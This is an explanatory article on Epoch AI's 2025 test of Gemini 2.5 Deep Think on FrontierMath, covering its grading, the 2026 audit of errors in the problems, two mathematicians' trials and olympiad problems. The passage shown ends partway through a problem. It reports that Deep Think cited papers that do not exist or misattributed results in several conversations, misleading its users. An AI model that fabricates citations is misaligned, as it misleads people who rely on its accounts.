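# Epoch AI's 2025 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath and other math tests

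## What did Epoch AI test, and how did Deep Think score?

On 9 October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, published *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Greg Burnham wrote and Google commissioned. Deep Think is a setting of Google's Gemini 2.5 language model that uses extra computation on each question. The main part of the test was FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of several hundred hard problems with short answers that a program can check. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the base set (Tiers 1–3) and 10% of those in a smaller research-level set (Tier 4). Both scores were records. In June 2026 Epoch replaced this version of the benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of its problems.

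### FrontierMath

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models already scored above 90% on older mathematics tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which left little room to tell strong models apart. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, presented new problems from more than 60 mathematicians, ranging from computational number theory to algebraic geometry. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. They gave six leading models a Python environment to experiment in, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

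Epoch AI tested Deep Think on a version of FrontierMath with 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to early research material, and Tier 4 had the other 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days. Epoch has also given estimates of weeks, but only for Tier 4.

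Every problem has a definite answer, often an integer but sometimes a matrix or a symbolic expression. A script compares the model's answer with the stored one, which makes hundreds of problems easy to grade with almost no subjective judgment, but nobody reads the model's argument. To make lucky guesses unlikely, Besiroglu and colleagues asked for answers large or intricate enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A model could still reach the right answer through an informed shortcut instead of a sound argument.

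Most of the problems are also secret. Language models learn from text on the web, so a problem whose solution is online tests a model's memory as much as its mathematical ability. Epoch has published only twelve of the 350 problems, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, and leaves these out of its scores. The 29% is therefore a share of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and the 10% is a share of the 48 in Tier 4.

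### The model

Google released Deep Think to the public at the start of August 2025, but only in its Gemini app and only for AI Ultra subscribers. The plan cost $249.99 a month, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly*. Subscribers got a fixed number of Deep Think prompts a day.

Deep Think uses the extra computation for what Google calls parallel thinking. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that the model generates many ideas at once, considers them side by side, and may revise or combine them before settling on an answer. It also gets more time to think than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google trained it to work this way with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the training also drew on theorem-proving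 data, and the model had access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025.

Epoch tested the public release of Deep Think, which people often confuse with a more famous version. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that this advanced version had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. It solved five problems perfectly and earned 35 of 42 points, as graded by the olympiad's coordinators. It takes hours to work on a hard problem, and Google gave it only to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The public release is a faster "variation" of it. On the same six problems, the public release earned 60.7% of the points in Google's internal evaluation, enough for a bronze medal. A failure in Epoch's test is therefore no evidence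 that the gold-medal version would have failed too.

### How Epoch ran the test

Epoch normally runs FrontierMath through an API, an interface that lets one program send questions to another. Deep Think had no API, so four evaluators on Epoch's staff typed or pasted all 350 problems into the Gemini app over several days.

Epoch's grading software requires each answer as a small Python function named `answer()`, which it runs for at most 30 seconds. The prompt therefore asked Deep Think to explain its reasoning and finish with such a function, and specified the type of object to return, such as an integer. Epoch developed this wording on the ten public problems from Tiers 1–3, and found that Deep Think did as well with it as with the bare problem text. With so few problems, Epoch probably would not have noticed if the prompt had lowered the score by a few percentage points.

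The evaluator then gave Deep Think one conversational turn per problem, with no hints or follow-up questions. The evaluator recorded the whole response, saved the Python code in a separate file, and took a screenshot to prove that the app was in Deep Think mode. Another evaluator checked the screenshots. The team also set the app not to store the conversations or use them for training, because the problems were private and were being sent to Google's servers.

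When Deep Think returned no response, the evaluators retried up to ten times and kept the first response they got, even if it was wrong. Nine problems never got a response. After earlier API failures with other Gemini models, Epoch AI retried at least ten times and then marked the problem wrong. If it followed the same rule here, the nine missing responses lowered Deep Think's score on Tiers 1–3 by at most three points, and by much less if it would have solved those problems at its usual rate.

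This setup differs from Epoch's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and limits the total amount of text. In the scaffold, the model repeatedly writes Python and reads the output, then submits its answer through a dedicated tool. Epoch measures the text limit in tokens (chunks of a few characters each). The limit was 100,000 tokens in October 2025, and Epoch raised it tenfold a month later because models kept reaching it. Deep Think had its own code execution and web search, and worked under whatever limits Google had built into the app. The 29% is the score of a Google product as a subscriber would use it, and Epoch AI conceded that it is not completely comparable with scores from the scaffold.

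Deep Think could search the web, which most of its competitors could not do because the scaffold offered no search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends allowing search on the ground that the problems are not public and that looking up papers is a fair way to do mathematics. It is hard to tell how much Deep Think used search. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), published eight days after the evaluation, includes Deep Think in a pool of models but describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as the only one there with web search. That looks like a mistake, since Google's own description of the app and Epoch's two other accounts say that Deep Think searches the web.

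### The scores and their margins

Epoch ran the benchmark once, and Deep Think solved 29% of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. If we treat those problems as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share solved and *n* is the number of problems. This gives √(0.29 × 0.71 / 290), or about 2.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 34%.

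The Tier 4 score is much less certain. Deep Think solved 5 of 48 problems, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points. The usual range of two standard errors either way is unreliable with so few successes. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, runs from about 5% to 22%. Solving one more or one fewer problem changes the score by about two points, and a model can solve different problems on different runs. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, and it solved six problems each time but eight different problems in total.

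| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Published score | 29% (about 84 problems) | 10% (5 problems) |
| Standard error | 2.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Correct answers that Epoch accepted despite bad format | 8 | 1 |
| Score under strict marking | about 26% | about 8% |

The scores in the last two rows include nine correct answers that Epoch accepted even though they broke the format instructions, eight in Tiers 1–3 and one in Tier 4. Without them, the scores fall to about 76 of 290 and 4 of 48. Deep Think broke the instructions on 19 problems in total. A strict grader would have given it zero for all of them, but Epoch checked them by hand. In ten cases the model wrote no Python function, but four of those responses clearly gave the right answer in the text. In six it wrote the function twice, in a way that did not copy out of the app as valid code, and two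 of these were correct once an evaluator had cleaned them up. Two more answers were correct but of the wrong type, and one was correct but in a function with the wrong name.

Epoch AI argued that it had imposed the Python format only for its own convenience, and that what mattered was whether the right answer appeared in the chat. That seems fair, since a mathematician using the app would not have cared what a function was called. The evaluators also had little room for favouritism, because they had to check whether a definite number or expression was present, not judge the quality of an argument. Lenient marking is more of a problem when comparing Deep Think with other models, because a model on the scaffold submits its answer through a dedicated tool, and Epoch does not describe a similar rescue of badly formatted answers there. The three points that lenient marking added on Tiers 1–3 are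 slightly more than one standard error, so they matter little when judging how good Deep Think was, but rather more when judging whether it was ahead.

### Who paid, and who had seen the problems

Google paid for the evaluation. Epoch says at the top of the report that it kept editorial control and that it sells such evaluations to developers as a service. Elon Musk's company xAI had similarly paid Epoch for testing the model Grok 4 in July 2025. A sponsor had little room to influence the scores, because the answer key existed before the test and a program did most of the marking. The remaining choices were about retries and lenient marking, and Epoch disclosed both, with counts. A sponsor might more plausibly influence the framing, or whether a bad result is published at all. The report does include many unflattering findings, such as false citations and two olympiad problems that Deep Think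 failed every time.

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core FrontierMath problems, which make up Tiers 1–3. At the time of the test, it had all 300 problem statements and the solutions to 247 of them. It also had the statements and solutions for 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Google, like most other developers, had only the twelve public sample problems.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know these terms when they signed up. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. It called its own communication inadequate. It also said that it can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else. Tamay Besiroglu of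 Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Because a verbal promise is hard to audit, Epoch AI keeps the solutions to a held-out set of problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it holds, its models should do worse on the held-out problems than on the rest. Epoch AI reported no statistically significant difference. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check can detect only large gaps. Tiers 1–3 have 53 held-out problems, so for a model that solves about a quarter of the benchmark, the gap would have to reach some 13 percentage points to be significant in a single run. If OpenAI did train on the solutions, Deep Think's records would be more impressive, because it beat OpenAI's models without that help.

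### The audit of 2026

Errors in the problems turned out to be the larger trouble with the scores. Epoch had always known that some problems were faulty. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI said its original estimate of the error rate was 7% and that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative.

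Epoch made the first fixes to Tier 4 in January 2026, and they were small. It found a fault in its grading of one problem and a mistake in the statement of another. It also corrected a public sample problem for which several models had been answering 281718171540. That answer was correct for the problem as written, but not for the one its author had in mind. When a benchmark like this contains an error, models tend to get no credit for correct mathematics because the answer key is for a slightly different problem.

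Then Epoch turned AI models on the benchmark itself. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then went through the problems, and the count rose. The corrected benchmark, v2, came out on 12 June. By the tally in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, and it corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed 7. That makes 147 of 350, or 42%, six times the original estimate. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. (Its total of 338 happens to equal the number of private problems in v1, an invitation to confusion.)

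The early reviews missed many errors. A second reviewer has perhaps a few hours for a problem that can occupy a specialist for days, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". A reviewer could easily find the idea of a problem sound and overlook a wrong sign or a missing condition. The models of 2026 could solve most of the benchmark, so a disagreement between a model and the answer key had become a reason to suspect the key.

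Flawed problems probably lowered Deep Think's scores. A model gains an undeserved point from a flawed problem only if it gives the same wrong answer as the problem's author. This is unlikely when answers are large and intricate, though a model could do it by taking the same faulty shortcut. Much more often, the model loses a point because of the flaw. Consistent with this, when Epoch AI scored models on v2, the results were higher across the board and the rankings were similar.

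The size of the bias in Deep Think's score is uncertain. If the errors in Tiers 1–3 fell evenly on public and private problems, about 124 of the 290 private problems were flawed and 166 were sound. If all of Deep Think's roughly 84 correct answers came from sound problems, it solved about half of those, and 29% badly understates what it could do. If many of the flaws made no difference to its answers, the true figure is much closer to 29%. The same arithmetic for Tier 4 gives a range from 10% to about 17%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the flawed problems may have been harder than the others. Still, they show that the audit revealed far more uncertainty than the standard errors covered.

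A new run would settle it, but there is no sign that Epoch has made one. In a post that appears in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch wrote that it had added v2 scores for "a selection of notable models". It named recent Claude Opus models and promised Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models next, but did not mention Deep Think. As of 17 November 2026, the v2 changelog still had only its June entry. The evaluators saved every response, so where only the answer key was wrong, Epoch could easily regrade the old answers, as it did for other models in January. Where the problem statement has changed, someone would have to give the 2025 model the new version by hand.

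## What could Deep Think do with known mathematics?

Burnham thinks Deep Think set the record because it knew more of the relevant mathematics than earlier models and carried out long calculations more accurately. He does not credit it with much originality. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath partly to test creative problem solving, but Burnham is unsure how well it does so, because someone who already knows a technique doesn't need to invent it. The techniques that FrontierMath problems require are often somewhere in the literature, even when the problem's author believes otherwise. One contributor thought nobody had written down the formula his problem relied on, but an AI model then found it in slides he had made and forgotten.

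Burnham adds in a note that most human mathematical reasoning may work this way too. Still, the score cannot show whether the model came up with an idea itself or had read it, because the grader sees only the final answer.

### The problem authors' ratings

When Epoch built Tiers 1–3, it asked each problem's author to rate from 1 to 5 how much background knowledge, precision and creativity the problem required. Burnham compared these ratings with Deep Think's results.

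| Rating | Correlation with success | p-value | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | -0.22 | below 0.00001 | 4.8% |
| Precision | -0.24 | below 0.00001 | 5.8% |
| Creativity | -0.09 | 0.07 | 0.8% |

The minus signs mean that Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the rating were unrelated to success. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the first two correlations, but the p-value for creativity is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

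All three correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains, and here that share is always below 6%. A rise of one standard deviation in the precision rating goes with a fall of about 11 percentage points in Deep Think's chance of success, compared with about 4 points for creativity. These conversions are approximate, and Epoch may have used a rank-based coefficient, because the published p-values are smaller than ordinary correlations of this size would give on 290 problems. Some weakness is unavoidable because the authors had no common standard for their ratings. One person's 4 for creativity may be another's 2, and that kind of noise pulls any correlation towards zero.

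The ratings support Burnham's reading only loosely. They show where Deep Think failed more often, not what had improved since earlier models, and most of the other models Epoch evaluated showed the same pattern. A model with perfect command of the literature would show no correlation with the background rating, so the correlation of -0.22 suggests that limited knowledge was still holding Deep Think back. The weak correlation with the creativity rating could mean that Deep Think often used knowledge in place of creativity, or that problem writers are bad at judging how creative their own problems are.

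Wrong answer keys may also have affected the result for the precision rating. Epoch calculated the correlations before it made the corrections in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and a long, delicate calculation gives a problem's author more chances to make a mistake. If the most intricate problems more often had wrong answer keys, Deep Think would appear to do worse on them even if its own calculations were perfect.

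Performance varied more clearly with the tiers, which reflect a judgment of overall difficulty. Deep Think solved about half of the problems in the easiest tier and fewer as the tiers got harder, as did GPT-5.

### A worked example

Watching the model solve a problem gives better support for Burnham's reading. Most of FrontierMath is private, so Epoch AI could show this in detail only for a variant of one public sample problem. The variant, which resulted from a mathematical typo, is somewhat more straightforward than the problems Epoch aims for even in the lower tiers. Deep Think, GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy were among the first models to solve it, though none did so every time.

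The public text, reprinted in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, defines a function that rearranges a list of distinct numbers. The function is applied to the numbers from 1 to 10¹² in random order, and the solver must find how many times, on average, a number in the resulting list comes directly before a smaller one.

The first step is to recognise the function as the one combinatorialists call the stack-sorting map, *s*. If *m* is the largest number in a list, *L* is everything to its left and *R* is everything to its right, then *s*(*LmR*) = *s*(*L*)*s*(*R*)*m*. The map applies the same rule to each side, joins the results, and puts *m* at the end. *Stack-Sorting Preimages of Permutation Classes* (2018) gives the example of 3142, where 4 is the largest number, with 31 on its left and 2 on its right. The left side becomes 13 and the right side stays the same, so the result is 1324. This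 list is not fully sorted because 3 still comes right before 2, which mathematicians call a descent.

Nobody can check every ordering of a trillion numbers, so the next step needs a formula. Defant (2020), in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*, proved that for a random ordering of *n* − 1 numbers, the expected number of descents after stack-sorting is

(3 − (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/*n*!)) × *n* − 1.

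The sum of reciprocal factorials approaches *e*, about 2.71828, so for large *n* the bracket is almost exactly 3 − *e*, or 0.2817181715409… With *n* = 10¹² + 1, the formula gives about 281,718,171,540.24. Its whole part is 281,718,171,540, the answer that models kept giving until Epoch corrected the problem.

Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula. When it tried to derive it instead, it succeeded only by computing the average for short lists and guessing the general rule. Proving the formula is much harder. Defant used free probability, a theory developed for quantities that do not commute, and remarked that standard methods offer no clear way even to show that the average number of descents, divided by *n*, approaches a limit.

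Guessing the rule is fairly easy by comparison. For lists of one, two, three and four numbers, the average number of descents is 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12. Adding 1 to each average and dividing by one more than the length of the list gives 1/2, 1/3, 7/24 and 17/60. The gaps between these are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/120, which are 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5!. Anyone who spots the factorials can guess nearly the whole formula without knowing why it is true. Deep Think used this kind of extrapolation, though it may have arranged the numbers differently.

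Burnham found the computation impressive but noted that it avoids any deeper understanding of the subject. When Besiroglu and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they had reviewers check that pattern matching could not generally replace understanding. Here the model got a correct answer in the way the reviewers were meant to rule out. This does not prove that the reviewers failed, because the public sample is easier than the private problems.

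When Deep Think recalled the formula, it wrongly credited a 2000 paper by Mireille Bousquet-Mélou, which does not contain the result. The mistake is understandable because Bousquet-Mélou did work on stack-sorting. According to Defant, she found a recurrence for a different quantity, the number of orderings that the map can produce. When the evaluator asked about the source, Deep Think named Defant's paper but gave the wrong journal and two broken links.

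Deep Think solved five of the harder Tier 4 problems, including one that no other developer's model had solved before. The problem's author, Jonathan Novak, explained that it belongs to a fairly large class of limits in random matrix theory, the study of matrices with random entries, and that essentially the same argument computes them all. He called Deep Think's approach "identical to what I had in mind", so the model used a method that specialists already knew. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary version of the model, had already solved the problem in its initial run without Epoch noticing. The solution is therefore not evidence that Deep Think's extra computation let it do mathematics that the ordinary version couldn't.

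### Two mathematicians try it

Epoch AI also paid two professional mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik, to use Deep Think and comment on it. Ivanisvili gave it eight hard problems from his own research, often in long conversations. He asked it to summarise complex results in some and to give its view of open problems in others. It summarised one of his highly technical papers well, mentioning the right ideas and leaving out the less relevant technicalities. Given a problem that mathematicians had only recently solved, it laid out a plausible strategy and correctly identified the main obstacle. Ivanisvili doubted that its suggestions for overcoming the obstacle would work, but he considered the outline meaningful progress.

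In six of the eight cases, Deep Think cited papers that did not exist or did not contain what it claimed. It once claimed that two of Ivanisvili's collaborators had found a counterexample to a conjecture, which made the error easy for him to spot. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. He gave GPT-5 Pro the same eight problems and found its references substantially better, but he judged Deep Think to be on a par with other leading models on the mathematics.

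Romik set more varied tasks and had a better experience. He asked Deep Think to look for errors in his graduate textbook. Many of the errors it reported weren't real, apparently because it had misread the PDF, but it found inconsistent notation across several pages and a logical mistake in the commentary on a proof. It also solved a couple of the book's exercises, one of which required a diagram based on the geometry of complex logarithms. It gave a correct proof of a number theory lemma that he wanted to understand better, and explained how the conclusion would change under weaker assumptions.

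Romik had also devised two challenge problems in the style of Tier 4. Deep Think solved the first by linking it to known techniques and applying them heuristically. It failed the second, which he thought demanded more original thinking. OpenAI's older and smaller o3-mini had once solved that problem, which amazed him. He also asked Deep Think for a report on a famous open problem in number theory. He thought the report would be useful to someone starting work on the problem, but it contained no original ideas for solving it. Its citations appeared accurate, and one was to a recent paper he had not known about. The references that came with the lemma were sound too.

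Two mathematicians' assessments cannot establish much, because they set different tasks in different fields and each judged the answers alone, knowing which model had written them. Ivanisvili's eight problems were not a random sample of research questions, and even if they had been, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 93%. His comparison with GPT-5 Pro is the most informative part because both models were given the same problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that two other mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, praised Grok 4's literature search, but they asked it different questions, so their praise is little help in comparing it with Deep Think.

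*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google researchers, describes another success, in which the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to prove the key inequality in a generalisation of a known theorem about networks. Lee is a co-author of the report. GPT-5 Pro could also prove the inequality, with some back and forth. Most of the report concerns Aletheia, a research agent built on a later version of Deep Think. The team judged that Aletheia's successes seemed to come from clever technical manipulation or "vast knowledge retrieval" rather than from what mathematicians would call genuine creativity. This is decent support for Burnham's view, since it comes from the developer and concerns a stronger system, though the team admitted that creativity is subjective.

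### Why the citations went wrong

Feng and colleagues found that a model without search often invented the papers it cited, and that internet access alone did not fix this. Extensive training in using search made fictitious titles and authors much rarer. The remaining errors were subtler, with the model citing real papers for results they did not contain. For example, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos.

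Deep Think made both kinds of error. The first kind suggests that it either did not search or made poor use of what it found. Romik may have gotten better results because he asked about a famous open problem, which has a large and well-indexed literature, whereas Ivanisvili asked about the edge of his own field. This is only a guess, since there was just one tester in each case.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) had strong models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, write research-level proofs. When no separate program checked the citations, "a high percentage" of them had the same kind of fault. A proof with a false citation may depend on a lemma that nobody has proved, so their system has a separate agent check each cited statement against its source.

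### A different approach to geometry

Geometry was the only area where Burnham saw Deep Think take an approach that was new to him. Other models usually solve contest geometry by placing the figure in a coordinate system and working through the equations. Burnham calls these solutions "grinds". They are long and tedious by human standards, but they usually work. His example is a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest. The task is to rotate the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60° counterclockwise around the origin and find the point in the fourth quadrant (positive *x*, negative *y*) where the original and rotated curves meet.

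In the grind, the rotation formula turns the parabola's equation into

*x*² + 2√3*xy* + 3*y*² + 2√3*x* − 2*y* − 16 = 0.

Substituting *y* = *x*² − 4 leaves an equation of the fourth degree,

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

This factors as (*x*² + √3*x* − 4)(3*x*² − √3*x* − 10) = 0. Of its four roots, only *x* = (√19 − √3)/2, about 1.31, corresponds to a point in the fourth quadrant.

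A clever human can avoid nearly all of this. The parabola is symmetric about the *y*-axis, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*. Reflection doesn't move points on that line, so the new parabola crosses it at the same points as the original. Setting *x*² − 4 = −√3*x* gives *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0, which is the first factor of the quartic, and the quadratic formula then gives the same answer.

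Epoch AI found that Deep Think's solution was closer to this one. It started from the fact that a rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin. The meeting point *P* is the rotated copy of some point *Q* on the original parabola, so *P* and *Q* are equally far from the origin. On the parabola *x*² equals *y* + 4, so the squared distance is *y*² + *y* + 4, and *P* and *Q* must have either equal heights or heights that add up to −1. If the heights are equal, the two points are mirror images in the *y*-axis, 60° apart as seen from the origin, so *P* lies on the line *y* = −√3*x*. The short calculation above then completes the solution. Burnham calls the approach more conceptual because an observation about the figure replaces most of the algebra. It was the first time he had seen a model solve the problem this way, though frontier models had been getting the right answer since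 February 2025.

He noticed something similar in the one geometry problem of the 2025 IMO. OpenAI's gold-medal model solved it entirely with coordinates. Google's, of which the tested Deep Think is a variation, mostly used abstract arguments, several of them about cyclic quadrilaterals, four-sided figures whose corners all lie on one circle. The two models' solutions to most of the other problems were much alike.

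Burnham's tentative explanation is that Google trained Deep Think on data generated by AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google system specialised in Euclidean geometry. AlphaGeometry works without coordinates, in a formal language with built-in concepts such as the cyclic quadrilateral. A Google DeepMind executive has said that the company used AlphaProof, its system for writing computer-checked proofs, to generate training data for Deep Think, but Burnham knew of no equally explicit confirmation for AlphaGeometry. The hypothesis fits the olympiad solution better than the parabola solution, because parabolas lie outside the classical geometry of lines and circles. It can explain both only if Deep Think carried the coordinate-free approach over to a different kind of problem. Burnham saw no qualitatively new approaches in other areas of mathematics, and he thought the finding might matter little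 if it applies only to Euclidean geometry.

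## Which problems remained out of reach?

Burnham took the hardest part of his test from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The organisers choose problems that need no advanced knowledge, so the difficulty has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from an unfamiliar set-up. That makes the contest a better test of original thinking than FrontierMath, where a model with broad knowledge can often recall or look up the technique it needs. Graders also read the whole argument, and Epoch AI noted that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of a problem's seven points. The contest is hard to use at scale because it has only six new problems a year and people have to mark every proof.

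### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved the same five of the six olympiad problems as Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, not the olympiad's coordinators, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that these results revealed little, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen's MOHS scale runs in steps of five, with 25 for "medium", 35 for "tough", 40 for "hard" and 50 for "brutal". The table gives the ratings for the 2025 problems and for two 2024 problems that Burnham later gave to Deep Think.

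| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, problem 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Both gold-level models solved it |
| 2025, problem 2 | Geometry | 20 | Both solved it |
| 2025, problem 3 | Number theory | 25 | Both solved it |
| 2025, problem 4 | Number theory | 15 | Both solved it |
| 2025, problem 5 | Algebra | 15 | Both solved it |
| 2025, problem 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Neither solved it |
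| 2024, problem 5 (Turbo the snail) | Combinatorics | 35 | Public Deep Think failed ten times |
| 2024, problem 6 (aquaesulian functions) | Algebra | 40 | Public Deep Think failed ten times |

No problem in the 2025 contest had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, the range where results would have been informative. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 at the USAMO, the American national contest, so solving five problems rated 25 or below did not show a new ability. Problem 6 was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid and leave exactly one square bare in every row and column. The answer is 2,112, far below the naive guess of 4,048, and no language model even found the number.

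Burnham did credit the gold-level models with reliability, because they had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs with no logical gaps. He drew no conclusion from the public version's bronze-level score of 61% in Google's own test. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 32% when it could pick the best of 32 drafts, and he did not think the remaining points on the five easier problems would reveal much.

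### Was the forecast wrong?

Before the contest, Burnham published a forecast giving a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce either a qualitatively creative solution or any solution to problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest of their day. Solving five of the six problems requires solving at least one of those two, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of the result that occurred.

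His explanation is that problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. It concerns functions *f* on the positive integers for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*), and the task is to find how large *f*(*n*) can get compared with *n*. Setting *a* = *b* = *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n*. Trying prime numbers next shows that either *f*(*n*) = *n* for all *n* or *f* takes only powers of 2 as values, and a little more work gives a maximum of 4*n*. Both gold-level models used this approach, as people do.

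This is a fair account of the problem. Chen's rating supports it, and at least 16% of the contestants solved each of the five problems the models solved. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, solved problem 3 in a test that allowed it four attempts, each the best of 32 drafts. Burnham had also warned in advance that medals depend heavily on which problems come up.

As a defence of the 5%, it is weaker. The ratings in Chen (2025), *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, go back to 2000, and problem 3 or problem 6 has a rating of 25 or lower in three of the 25 contests up to 2024. Counting ratings of 30, a level Deep Think had already reached once, makes it six. So the chance of an accessible problem in one of those positions was somewhere between 12% and 24%, before allowing for any progress by the models. A forecast of 5% makes sense only if the models would usually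 have failed such a problem. Burnham was unlucky, but he was also too confident. (Chen calls the ratings personal opinion and "a whole lot of nonsense", so the percentages are rough.)

### Turbo the snail

To fill the gap in the 2025 contest, Burnham chose two problems from the 2024 contest, one that mainly tests creativity and one that mainly tests intricate proof. He gave Deep Think each problem ten times.

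In the first, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, the attempt ends and he starts again from the top, remembering every cell he has visited. The question is how many attempts he needs to be certain of getting across.

The answer is 3. Going straight down one column after another also works, because one column has no monster, but it can take up to 2,023 attempts. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) first shows that two attempts are not enough. Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in row 2, and on the next attempt he may meet another in the first cell he enters in row 3.

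In the three-attempt strategy, Turbo spends his first attempt walking along row 2 until he meets its monster. If the monster is not at either end of the row, he can pass it on the left or the right, drop to row 3, and step into the square directly below it. The rest of that column is safe because its only monster is above him. Row 3 has only one monster, so it cannot block both routes. Turbo tries one side on the second attempt and, if necessary, the other on the third.

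The harder case is a monster at the end of the row, say in column 1, because Turbo can get around it on only one side. He goes down a staircase instead. He enters row 2 at column 2, steps right to column 3, goes down to row 3, steps right to column 4, and so on. If he meets nothing, he reaches the bottom on the second attempt. If he meets a monster in some row, every other cell in that row is safe. On the third attempt he follows the staircase to the row above, drops down just to the left of the monster, and walks left to column 1. The only monster in that column is in row 2, so he can go straight down.

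The strategy is hard to find because the second attempt has two purposes. It may succeed outright, and if it fails, it has marked out a safe path to a column that Turbo already knows to be clear. Chen shows that knowing only the monsters' positions would not be enough after two attempts, so any winning strategy must also use the remembered safe cells.

Deep Think gave the answer 3 in four of its ten attempts, each time with an invalid argument. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns and then tried to prove abstractly that some third route must work, without specifying the route. If the monsters in those columns are at least two rows apart, Turbo can cross from one column to the other between them. But Turbo cannot pass between monsters that are diagonal neighbours, and when the monsters form one long diagonal across the board, almost every pair of neighbouring columns has this arrangement.

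In four other attempts Deep Think answered 2,022. It noticed that a long diagonal of monsters matters, but gave it too much weight and missed the staircase. At the olympiad, its four correct answers would have earned at most one point each. A program that checks only final answers would have marked all four correct, though FrontierMath problems are meant to prevent this by having answers that are harder to guess than 3.

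Burnham had already seen OpenAI's o4-mini-high fail at the problem in all 100 tries. In August 2025 he also reported that the public Deep Think had failed six times on his favourite olympiad problem, which from his description must be this one. Deep Think's sixteen failures in sixteen tries are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 17%, so it may have been able to solve the problem occasionally.

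### The aquaesulian functions

The second problem is a more traditional one, and only 1% of contestants got full marks on it. It calls a function *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers aquaesulian if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *x* + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*).

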